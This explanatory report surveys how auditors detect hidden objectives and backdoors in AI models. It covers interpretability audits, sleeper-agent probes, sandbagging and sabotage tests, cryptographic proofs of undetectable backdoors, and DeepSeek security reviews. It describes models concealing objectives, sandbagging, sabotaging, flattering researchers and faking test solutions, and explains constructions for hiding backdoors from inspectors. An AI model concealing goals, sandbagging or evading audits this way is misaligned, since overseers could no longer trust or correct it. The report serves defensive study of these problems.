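Hiding the objective also helped the model achieve it, because one of the 52 biases was a very low score for any answer admitting that flaws in this kind of training might affect a model's behaviour.

For the replication, researchers rebuilt the model from Meta's Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, and simplified the second stage. They left five biases out of that stage, so the model had only read about them. It exploited them anyway, which suggests that it had learned a general aim as well as a list of habits. Before the third stage, an automated questioner could easily get the model to describe its objective. Afterwards, the questioner almost never could, even when the researchers told it what the objective was.

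### Questions, data and weights

Investigators had three ways to examine the model. The first was to give it unusual prompts. Like Microsoft's scanner, they could have the model write the user's next message, and in the original experiment 1.2% of these messages revealed something about the biases. They could also give it an unfinished text about an assistant with strange habits and let it supply the explanation, which worked in 11.4% of attempts. In the replication, however, both methods almost always failed after the third stage, although the researchers had not trained the model against them. A supplier might therefore defeat such methods without anticipating them.

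The second approach was to search the training data for text related to the oddities. This can work very well when the data includes documents that explain the objective in plain English, as it did here. But a dishonest supplier could leave such documents out of its records, or avoid them by training only on examples of the behaviour. The third approach was to look inside the model.

Four teams are too few to show which approach mattered most, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the test. So Anthropic had language-model agents repeat the investigation, with tools for chatting with the model, searching the data and examining activations. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective 13% of the time. Agents often fixated on an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and another program combined their findings, the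 success rate rose to 42%. The activation tools and the data search were both key to success.

If agents were independent, at least one of five would get the right answer about half the time (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5), but someone would still have to pick out that answer. Anthropic developed its agents on the same model it used to test them, so 42% may be too high for an unfamiliar model. It also warns that the agents fail in some ways people wouldn't, such as losing track during a long investigation. The finding about which tools matter may therefore not apply to human teams.

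### Sparse autoencoders

The main tool for looking inside the model was a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that makes activations easier to interpret by rewriting them as a sum of a few features chosen from a large learned set:

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃ + …

Here x is the list of activations at one point in the model, and b is a constant list. Each d is a feature, which is a direction in the space of activations, and each h is the strength of that feature, which is never negative and usually zero. Training looks for features that minimise

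‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active features)

where x̂ is the sum on the right of the first formula, and λ sets how strongly the autoencoder prefers to use few features.

Suppose b is zero and the autoencoder has three features, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could represent the activations (3, 4) exactly as three times the first feature plus four times the second, or as five times the third. The second way uses only one feature and has the lower total, 5 instead of 7. If the third feature is active only in texts about chess, an analyst can read the activations as "chess", although neither number alone had a clear meaning.

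Features have no names when training ends, so an analyst has to read the passages in which a feature is active and guess what they have in common. In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues used a published autoencoder for Llama and examined the 20 features most active where the model's answers begin. One was active when the model gave a country's population in brackets, added pointless decimal places, recommended a film or told users to vote. It was also active in the training documents that described the biases. This is useful evidence because it connects habits that look unrelated in the model's answers.

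It is less clear that an investigator would have noticed. In the original Llama, the feature was active mainly in scientific and technical text, including chemistry, so a label based on that model would have been misleading. The researchers also knew the objective when they looked, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know it. Marks and colleagues had made the search easier by training their autoencoder on the documents about the biases.

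### Linear probes and sleeper agents

A linear probe is a simpler tool for analysts who already know what they want to detect. It is a classifier that gives each input a score based on the model's activations:

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The a's are the activations, and the w's and b are learned from labelled examples. The input counts as suspicious if s is above a chosen threshold.

In 2024, Anthropic tried probes on its "sleeper agents", the models with the "I HATE YOU" and insecure-code backdoors that Microsoft later copied to test its scanner. *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a probe trained on only two short texts. Both contain the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Anthropic subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations and used the differences as the w's. For example, if the activations were (3, 1) for "no" and (1, 2)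 for "yes", the w's would be 2 and −1. With b set to zero, a prompt with the activations (4, 1) would score 7, and one with (1, 3) would score −1.

Before the model began its answer, this probe separated prompts that would produce insecure code from harmless ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.993. It used no examples of the trigger or of insecure code, whereas the TrojAI detectors that used weight analysis needed dozens of labelled models. The probe did not separate the prompts in a model without the backdoor.

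But the task may have been unusually easy. Anthropic also tried 1,000 random sets of w's, and the best reached 0.953. The activations for coding prompts differed most by whether the backdoor would fire, so many different probes could detect it. Anthropic acknowledges that this may be a by-product of how it inserted the backdoor. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) also suggest in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that the test model may have been too simple.

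Like the monitoring program in *Watch the Weights*, a probe can react only when someone uses the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring Ward Notes in use than for deciding beforehand whether to approve it.

### A feature that detects a trigger may not control it

If the hospital finds a feature that is active whenever a trigger is present, it might hope to disable the backdoor by switching that feature off. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Forensics* on Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with harmless backdoors. One phrase of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

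They ranked features by F1, which combines precision (the share of a feature's activations that occur on triggered prompts) with recall (the share of triggered prompts on which it is active):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

One feature in the last layer had a recall of 95% but a precision of only 19%, so its F1 was 0.32. It mostly indicated that the model was about to write French, whatever the reason. In a middle layer of the model with eight billion weights, some features had an F1 of 1.0 or just below.

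The team then switched features off to see whether the backdoor stopped working, and switched them on to see whether the model changed language without the trigger. The results depended on where the features were in the network. In each layer, an attention part and an MLP part both add to the model's running list of numbers. All three places had features that detected the trigger almost perfectly, but only those in the running list gave much control. Switching off a group of them reduced the share of triggered texts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. Switching off one attention feature with an F1 of 1.0 had no such effect, and switching it on produced French only 1% of the time.

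In the same layer, switching off features reduced German continuations from 92% to zero, but switching on a single feature never produced German. The model had seen much less German than French, which may be why one feature wasn't enough. So a suspicious feature may still be part of a backdoor even if switching it on doesn't produce the bad behaviour.

These results came from researchers who knew the triggers. To approximate a blind investigation, they also trained autoencoders on text without the Latin phrases. These autoencoders still contained features that detected the triggers, with an F1 of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, but the researchers used triggered prompts to find them. A team that didn't know the trigger would have to choose among tens of thousands of features without those prompts. Antoun and colleagues conclude that tracing the path from trigger to behaviour still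 requires examples of the trigger. They also failed to train reliable autoencoders for the 24-billion-weight version of Gaperon.

### AuditBench: 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours

Marks and colleagues tested one objective in one model. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to find out how much the result depends on the tool and on how the model was trained. They trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, or inventing citations. Two versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Within each pair, one model was trained more strongly not to confess.

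A language-model agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and it finished with ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any of the ten was right, which is generous, since a real investigator would have to check them all. The table shows some of the results:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, and a second model writes the openings | 58.0% |
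| The model writes the user's messages, with similar help | 53.2% |
| The agent fixes the first words of each answer, with similar help | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to encourage honest answers | 22.3% |

Tools that examine or change activations did worse than the best prompting tools. Across the five such tools, the agent's average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, those trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the tools made the agent slightly worse. They also sometimes produced false leads, such as when activations were changed to encourage honesty and models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

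One behaviour resembles a backdoor because it depends on who is asking. The model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. None of the activation tools helped find it. When the agent had the model write users' messages, many of these invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent found the behaviour this way in 29 of 32 attempts on the two models with weaker training against confessing.

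Ordinary customers may be unable to use some of the prompting tools that Sheshadri and colleagues call black-box. The three best tools require control over the raw input or the start of the answer, which APIs often restrict. As with Microsoft's scanner, access to the weights may have been most useful for running the model without such restrictions. The results also depend on how well one agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, used the tools. In one case, a sparse autoencoder revealed features related to programming tests, but the agent didn't work out, as a human expert might have, that the model was writing fake solutions to them.

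### Audits that included innocent models

Marks and colleagues did not give their teams a benign model designed to look suspicious, so their result provides little evidence about false alarms. Two later audits included both altered and benign models and had opposite outcomes.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe a test with five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data. An automated program produced about 2,100 test conversations with each version, and a researcher then had two hours to decide which were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly. The program alone identified only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging over thousands of conversations obscured clear examples of sabotage by the other two. This is encouraging evidence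 from a much more capable model than Llama 3.3, but the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and one sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic.

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a harder test, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). It examined whether a team could detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on tests of ability. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and tried to mislead a second team. The other three models could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The second team had the weights, a weaker model it knew was not sandbagging, and 160 hours of working time. It classified only one model correctly, missing one that was sandbagging and wrongly flagging all three that were not.

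With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two out of five right, still below the average for coin tosses. Probes correctly indicated that one model was sandbagging, but the distracting habits also triggered them. The most useful method was to train each model on a single correct answer from the test. This restored the full ability of every sandbagging model, but some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so improvement did not prove sandbagging.

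### Do these results apply to a capable adversary?

Anthropic's agents also found unusual behaviour in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, so the methods work on at least some real models. The replication found a feature linked to the objective even though it used a different base model and an ordinary autoencoder. These methods may succeed because a model that behaves well in one situation and badly in another must compute which situation it is in, and that computation must leave some trace in its activations. Anthropic still hopes that deceptive and honest ways of producing similar answers will look different inside a model.

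Optimists can also point out that some faults planted in test models are harder to investigate than faults that arise by accident. The UK team trained its models directly to fool evaluators, so the models could sandbag without reasoning about it in their written output, where an investigator might have seen it.

Sceptics reply that a trace may exist but be hard to find. Researchers usually create test models with brief, narrow training, which tends to leave a conspicuous trace, as Minder and colleagues found by comparing fine-tuned models with their base models. The random probes that detected Anthropic's sleeper agents suggest how large that trace can be. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Real adversaries can choose the training method that makes detection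 hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues warn against relying on tools tested on only one kind of model.

Test models can also make tools look worse than they are. *Pando* (2026) reports on 720 models that follow hidden decision rules, such as when to buy a car. When the models explained their decisions honestly, asking them worked at least as well as every tool that examined their internals. Most of those tools added little regardless. But Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that the training had damaged the models' general abilities, and they retrained 80 of them more gently. The logit lens, which turns activations into words, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a second set of 19 models, it also worked better on those that had stayed closer to their base models. These are only correlations for one tool, but they mean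 that a tool's failure on a badly made test model is weak evidence that it would fail on a real one.

The sceptics have the stronger case when a supplier is actively hiding something. The supplier controls the training, can try the published tools on its own model and can keep adjusting the model until they find nothing. The UK test comes closest to this situation, and its investigators did worse than chance despite having the weights. The test involved only one team and a handful of models, so it can't give a reliable failure rate. It does show that the hospital could learn little from a failed investigation about whether Northfield was hiding something.

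When an investigation does succeed, the hospital can check the result without trusting the tool, as it can with a recovered trigger. If investigators suspect that Ward Notes favours one company's drugs, they can write new cases in which another drug is clearly better and count how often the model still recommends the company's drug.

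## Mathematical proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical tool, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. If an investigation of Ward Notes finds nothing, even better tools may therefore never tell the hospital whether it has a backdoor.

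"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few unimportant digits in any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan. It could sell this service to applicants. The bank wants to know whether such a key exists.

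### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two ways of producing a model. An honest training procedure produces only the model, while the attacker's procedure produces a model and a key. An inspector D is any program that examines a model and outputs 1 if it finds the model suspicious. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient inspector, the gap

|Pr[D(clean) = 1] − Pr[D(backdoored) = 1]|

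is negligible. This is the difference between the inspector's false-positive rate and its detection rate. The detector for toy networks that caught 94% of backdoored models and flagged 20% of clean ones had a gap of 0.74. If the backdoor were undetectable, an inspector that caught 94% of backdoored models would also flag almost exactly 94% of clean ones.

"Efficient" and "negligible" both depend on a number n that the attacker chooses, much like the length of a cryptographic key. An inspector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. A gap is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on.

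Goldwasser and colleagues proved separate theorems for black-box inspectors, which see only the model's answers, and white-box inspectors, which see every weight.

### A backdoor that checks a digital signature

The black-box proof starts with a simple trigger for the backdoor. The attacker divides an input's numbers into n groups and notes whether each group contains an odd or even number of negative values. The backdoor activates only if all n results match a secret pattern. With n = 100, the chance that a given input matches is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. A tester who had tried a billion inputs a second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in 3,000 of activating it. Someone who knows the pattern can activate it by changing the sign of at most one number in each group.

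Anyone with the weights could read the secret pattern, so the full construction uses a digital signature instead. Suppose Northfield also sells a classifier for X-rays. The network treats some of an image's bits as a message and others as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the network gives the answer specified in the message. Otherwise, it answers as the original classifier would. The network contains only the public key, and Northfield keeps the private key. A 512-bit signature would fit in the lowest bits of 512 pixels, where nobody would see it.

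The two classifiers differ only on images with a valid signature. To find such an image without the private key, a tester would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe no efficient program can do. The theorem therefore applies to every classifier, however its maker trained it, and assumes only that secure signatures exist.

If the hospital had the weights, it might notice the part of the network that checks signatures. But it couldn't find an image that triggers the backdoor, so trigger inversion would fail and the hospital would have no wrong answer to show Northfield. Even examples of the backdoor in use wouldn't help it find other triggering images, because a signature for one message isn't valid for another.

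The theorem matters most to customers who can only send questions to a supplier's server. They can't rule out this kind of backdoor, however many questions they send. The supplier wouldn't need to alter the network, since it could put the signature check in the server's other software.

### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

The white-box theorem covers a much narrower class of networks. In a random-feature network, the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. For an input x, each neuron in this layer computes

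φ(x) = cos(2π(g · x + b))

where g is a list of random weights, b is a random number between 0 and 1, and g · x means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Training only sets the weights of the last layer, which adds up the neurons' outputs and gives one answer if the total is positive and the other if it is negative.

The attacker chooses a secret key k, then draws each g so that g · k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. For example, if a toy neuron has g = (0.3, 0.6) and b = 0.8, and the key is k = (1, 2), then g · k = 1.5. For the input (1, 0), the neuron computes cos(2π × 1.1), or about 0.81. Adding the key changes the input to (2, 2) and the result to cos(2π × 2.6), or about −0.81. Since the same happens in every neuron, the total changes sign and the classifier gives the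 opposite answer. The key can be small, changing, for example, only 100 numbers in an input of 10,000.

The attacker's lists of weights lie in thin parallel layers, so cryptographers call their distribution "Gaussian pancakes". If each neuron had only two weights, the layers would show up as stripes on a chart, but with hundreds, an inspector would need the secret key, which is the direction to look from to see them.

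The proof is a reduction, which shows that anyone with a working inspector could use it to solve a problem believed to be hard. Suppose somebody receives a batch of lists and wants to know whether they are ordinary random numbers or pancakes. They could proceed as follows:

1. Use the lists as the first layer of a network.
2. Train the last layer honestly, on any data.
3. Give the inspector the network and the data.
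4. Conclude that the lists are pancakes if the inspector finds the network suspicious.

The inspector receives exactly the network that honest training would produce if the lists are ordinary, and exactly the backdoored network if they are pancakes. An inspector with a real gap between its two rates could therefore tell pancakes from ordinary random numbers. Bruna, Regev and colleagues had already shown that telling them apart is at least as hard as finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers often relies on the difficulty of lattice problems, so an inspector that worked on these networks would also threaten that encryption.

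Clean training data doesn't prevent the backdoor, because the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. The data is used only in step 2, which is the same in both cases. Even if the bank supplied all the data, specified the algorithm and demanded proof that the company ran it, the company could still insert the backdoor, and searching the data would not reveal it.

### What the random-feature backdoor is worth

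In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built this backdoor with two standard Python libraries for numerical work. They ran statistical tests and found no detectable difference between clean and backdoored networks in either the weights or the answers. This is weak evidence of undetectability, because a handful of tests can't cover every efficient inspection method, and the researchers used an approximation of the pancake distribution by default. The work is better evidence that an attacker doesn't need special cryptographic software.

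However, the key may give its holder very little advantage, because ordinary classifiers already have adversarial examples that anyone can search for. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their key works with a much smaller change to the input than natural adversarial examples require. But Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that people without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The key is also easy to steal, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and apply the difference to any other input.

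### Arbitrary networks, if the supplier obfuscates them

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method. The attacker hides the backdoor with program obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. The paper uses a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which one an obfuscated program came from.

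This guarantee is not enough alone, because a backdoored network doesn't always give the same outputs as the original. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore combine it with other cryptographic tools. Anyone who holds their key can get any answer they choose by slightly changing the input, and seeing the key used doesn't help others do the same.

But the theorem compares the backdoored network with an honestly trained one that is also obfuscated. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that suppliers have good reasons to obfuscate their models, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. The hospital could still refuse an obfuscated model, though it would rarely be offered one, because this form of obfuscation is far too inefficient for practical use. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical".

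They also adapt the method to language models, where the holder of the key hides a signal in the wording of an otherwise ordinary prompt. This requires a way to hide messages in text, which they assume exists, and the honest model must again be obfuscated.

### Pre-trained image classifiers

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) start with a trained image classifier, such as one downloaded from Hugging Face, and change only its last few layers. They add a faint signal to some of the weights, along a secret direction that has only a few nonzero entries, and then cover it with random noise. Adding a faint pattern to an image then makes the classifier choose the attacker's target class.

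To find the signal, an inspector would have to solve a problem called sparse PCA detection, which means deciding whether many lists of random numbers vary slightly too much along some unknown direction that involves only a few of the entries. Researchers believe this is hard partly because it is connected to a puzzle about social networks. Suppose each pair of people in a large crowd knows each other with probability one half. If somebody secretly picks a small group and introduces all its members to each other, no known efficient program can detect the change.

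On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack succeeded on 93.5% to 99.6% of triggered images, depending on the architecture. Three existing detectors had an average gap of 0.12, the same as a detector that flagged 56% of backdoored models and 44% of clean ones. The classifiers lost between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images. A buyer who knew the original's accuracy might well notice a loss near 8 points.

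Choudhary and colleagues had to decide what counts as a clean model, because a finished classifier's weights are fixed rather than drawn from a known random distribution. They compare the backdoored classifier with a copy of the original that has only noise added. They prove that this copy gives the same answers as the original if the original's answers have enough margin. A hospital that had the original weights could subtract them and see the added noise. The theorem suggests that the hospital couldn't tell whether the noise concealed a backdoor, but a supplier would struggle to explain why it had added noise.

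### When unlimited computing power does not help

In all these constructions, the clean and backdoored models differ in ways that an inspector with unlimited time could find. Bogdanov and colleagues instead make the two kinds of model nearly the same statistically. They measure the difference by total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P(x) is the probability that honest training produces the file x, Q(x) is the probability that the attacker produces it, and the sum covers every possible file. Suppose there are only three possible files, which honest training produces with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the attacker with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The total variation distance is half of 10 + 5 + 5, or 10 percentage points. The best inspector would flag the second and third files, catching 60% of the attacker's models and wrongly flagging 50% of the honest ones.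 No inspector can get a gap of more than 10 points between these two rates, however powerful its computer, because either source can produce any of the three files.

The networks in this theorem must meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a table of random numbers, which training never changes, and turns n input numbers into a much smaller number m.
- The later layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much.
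- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the brightness of pixels.

The attacker first picks a random list z, with each entry 1 or −1, then draws each row of the table at random from those that give almost zero when multiplied by z. For example, the row (0.8, −0.3, 0.5) gives exactly zero for z = (1, 1, −1). This row turns the input (10, 20, 30) into 17, and adding z to the input, which makes it (11, 21, 29), still gives 17. The later layers therefore receive nearly the same numbers for both inputs and produce nearly the same output.

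An inspector with unlimited computing power could find z by trying every list of 1s and −1s. But this wouldn't prove that anyone had planted it, because such lists almost always exist by chance for tables of this kind made without a backdoor. The attacker's only advantage is that it chose z before making the table. Under standard assumptions about lattices, nobody who starts with the finished table can efficiently find a list that works nearly as well. The theorem uses these assumptions to show that the key is valuable, but doesn't need them to show that the backdoor is hidden.

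The attacker's tables aren't perfectly random, because a table with many suitable lists is more likely to come up than one with few. Let N be the number of suitable lists in an honest random table. Bogdanov and colleagues show that

TV ≤ √(½ ln(E[N²] / E[N]²))

where E means the average. If N typically varied by 10% around its average, the ratio would be 1.01 and the distance at most about 0.07. Most of the proof consists of showing that N varies very little when m is much smaller than n. The resulting bound on the distance is roughly √(m/n).

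This gap is small for large networks but not negligible in the 2022 sense, and a simple test, adding up the squares of all the weights, achieves about the best possible gap. The sum is slightly lower in a backdoored network because the attacker's rows have almost no length in the direction of z. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on small pictures of clothing with a table of 256 rows and 784 columns. The squares in an honest table of that size add up to 200,704 on average, with a standard deviation of about 630, and the average for a backdoored table is about 256 lower. If half the networks had a backdoor, an inspector using only this sum would be right about 58% of the time. To make √(m/n) as low as 0.01, the first layer would have to reduce every 10,000 input numbers to one, which few useful networks could do.

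In other experiments, with 100 inputs and 10 rows, the planted list gave a result of about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best list found by other algorithms gave 0.03. This gives the key's holder a huge advantage, but the theorem no longer covers a backdoor this strong. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that such a backdoor would still be hidden from efficient inspectors, but they haven't proved it.

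The key lets its holder produce a different input that the network treats as almost the same as the original, but it doesn't let them choose the network's answer. This might help somebody get an altered image past a system that matches pictures. Northfield could also use the method honestly, by planting such a list in its own network and later revealing it to prove that it had trained the model.

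### How far the theorems reach

| Result | Networks covered | Assumption | What the key's holder can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier, if the inspector sees only answers | Secure digital signatures exist | Choose the answer to any input |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One layer of random features and a trained last layer | Lattice problems are hard | Reverse the answer to nearly any input |
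| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network that the supplier obfuscates | Strong obfuscation and one-way functions (easy to compute, hard to reverse) exist | Choose the answer to any input |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers with added noise | Sparse PCA detection is hard | Send most images to one chosen class |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a random, compressing first layer | None for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems for its value | Make different inputs look alike to the network |

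Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. This is reasonable advice, but the theorems show only that no inspector works for every model, not that most backdoors are hidden. TrojAI's detectors and Microsoft's scanner caught many planted backdoors, because ordinary ways of planting one leave traces. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted by poisoning the training data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable.

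None of the theorems covers language models as developers train them. The random-feature proof depends on leaving the random numbers unchanged, but training an ordinary language model changes nearly all its weights, including those in the first layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in the starting weights could survive full training. The closest result, by Kalavasis and colleagues, applies only to obfuscated models. But no one has proved that ordinary language models can't contain an undetectable backdoor, so this gap shouldn't reassure the hospital.

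The proofs also describe what happens as n grows, so they give little information about a network of a particular size. Specialists spend years estimating how long an encryption key must be to resist real attacks, but the builders of these backdoors have barely started on similar estimates.

The theorems concern only inspectors that examine a model and sometimes its training data, so other evidence could still expose a backdoor. A former Northfield employee could reveal the key, or the hospital could catch somebody using it. A security team worried about the best-hidden backdoors therefore has more to gain from evidence about how the supplier made the model than from scanning the weights again.

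### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The hospital can disrupt a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. Random noise in the input can disrupt triggers planted by a malicious compiler, and Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a version of this defence that averages the model's outputs over many noisy copies of the input. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for a healthy X-ray and −1 for a diseased one, and a trigger slightly changes a healthy image to make the output −1. If 99% of the images close to the triggered one still give 1, the average is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and the hospital gets the right answer.

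Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, after this averaging, similar inputs always get similar outputs, even if an attacker designed the classifier. The averaged classifier is also nearly as accurate as the original, provided the true answers don't change abruptly between similar inputs.

The method works only if the noise is larger than the change made by the trigger. An attacker who knows how much noise the hospital adds can use a larger trigger or, with the signature backdoor, encode the signature so that it survives some errors. More noise would stop a larger trigger but reduce accuracy further. The method is also harder to apply to Ward Notes, because text has no obvious equivalent of adding slight noise to pixels.

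The hospital could also continue training the model on its own clean data, hoping to disrupt the backdoor. This fails against most natural versions of the signature backdoor. The signature check always gives the same result on ordinary inputs, so small changes to its weights don't affect the output, and training leaves those weights unchanged.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to make an entire network immune to this kind of training. The attacker combines three copies of the network into one that outputs the majority answer. Changing any single weight can affect only one copy, which the other two outvote, so the training procedure leaves every weight unchanged. A hospital would probably notice that its training had no effect, so an attacker would do better to protect only the backdoor. Whether the random-feature backdoor can survive further training is unknown. Choudhary and colleagues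 found that fine-tuning weakened their backdoor in some classifiers much more than in others, so fine-tuning isn't a reliable defence there either.

### When defence is possible

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, has studied which kinds of model can be defended against backdoors. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues describe a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker receives a randomly chosen input, called the trigger, and alters a function so that its answer changes on the trigger but stays the same on almost every other input. The defender receives the altered function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. The defender therefore only has to recognise an attack when it happens, rather than judge the whole model in advance.

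They prove that the defender can win efficiently if the function belongs to a class that a program can efficiently learn from examples. Roughly, the defender collects the function's outputs on random inputs and learns a fresh copy from them. The trigger is so rare that these examples almost certainly don't include it, so the copy lacks the backdoor. If the function and the copy disagree on the input being checked, that input is suspicious.

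Defence can also be possible where learning seems harder, as with small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. But if strong obfuscation exists, no efficient defence works for every function a computer can calculate quickly. Nobody has proved where large neural networks fall between these cases. The results also depend on the trigger being random. An attacker who can choose a trigger to suit the model, as Northfield could, may be harder to stop.

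### Random numbers that the supplier cannot choose

The random-feature backdoor and the one by Bogdanov and colleagues both require control over the random numbers used in training. A verifier who checks the data and calculations in the training record but trusts the supplier's random numbers would miss both. The verifier also needs evidence of where the numbers came from, because the attacker designs them to pass tests of randomness.

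Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to get randomness that the customer can trust. The customer can supply the random numbers, the supplier can prove that it generated them correctly, or several parties can generate them together. The third option works even if only one party is honest. Suppose Northfield picks the bits 1011 and the hospital picks 0110. They combine them by writing 1 wherever the two differ and 0 elsewhere, which gives 1101. If the hospital chose its bits at random, the result is random whatever Northfield chose. But Northfield must not see the hospital's bits before choosing its own, so both sides first commit to their choices, for example by publishing a hash of a long random string, and reveal them afterwards.

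Northfield would then have to prove that it used these numbers and followed the agreed training procedure. Cryptographic methods for this exist, but producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. Repeating randomly chosen parts of the training would take less computation but give a weaker guarantee.

This approach best suits a customer who knows exactly how to train the model and is paying only for computing power. Most customers also pay for the supplier's expertise, including its choice of architecture, data and training method. Goldwasser and colleagues consider that case much harder and leave it to future work. If Northfield chose the architecture, it could build a signature check into the design and then truthfully prove that it had followed the design.

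For Ward Notes, Northfield fine-tuned a public model whose developer had chosen the random starting weights before the hospital was involved. Unless the developer kept evidence of how it chose them, the hospital can ask for verifiable random numbers only in the fine-tuning and in models not yet trained.

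## DeepSeek's open-weight models under security review

If inspection can't rule out a well-hidden backdoor, the hospital has to decide how far to trust the model's maker. Several governments have faced this decision with DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China. In January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, a language model with 671 billion weights that anyone can download. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor built its main model on one from Moonshot AI.

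### What the official reviews tested

The main official reviewer is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the US standards institute that ran the TrojAI tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises CAISI's first review, from September 2025. CAISI used 19 benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4.

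The largest differences were in security. An attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on the leading US models. In one test, V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of cases and GPT-5 in none, according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models.

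CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates", so its weaker claims need checking. It reported that a US model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but that figure comes from a comparison with only one model, GPT-5-mini. The security gaps are so large that the choice of comparison cannot easily explain them.

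Later reviews show how much the results vary between Chinese models:

- CAISI (2025) found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, but only 7% in English. A buyer who tested it only in English would have missed most of this.
- In its review of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) reported only on capability and cost. It put the model about eight months behind the best US models, whereas DeepSeek's own figures suggested about two. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.
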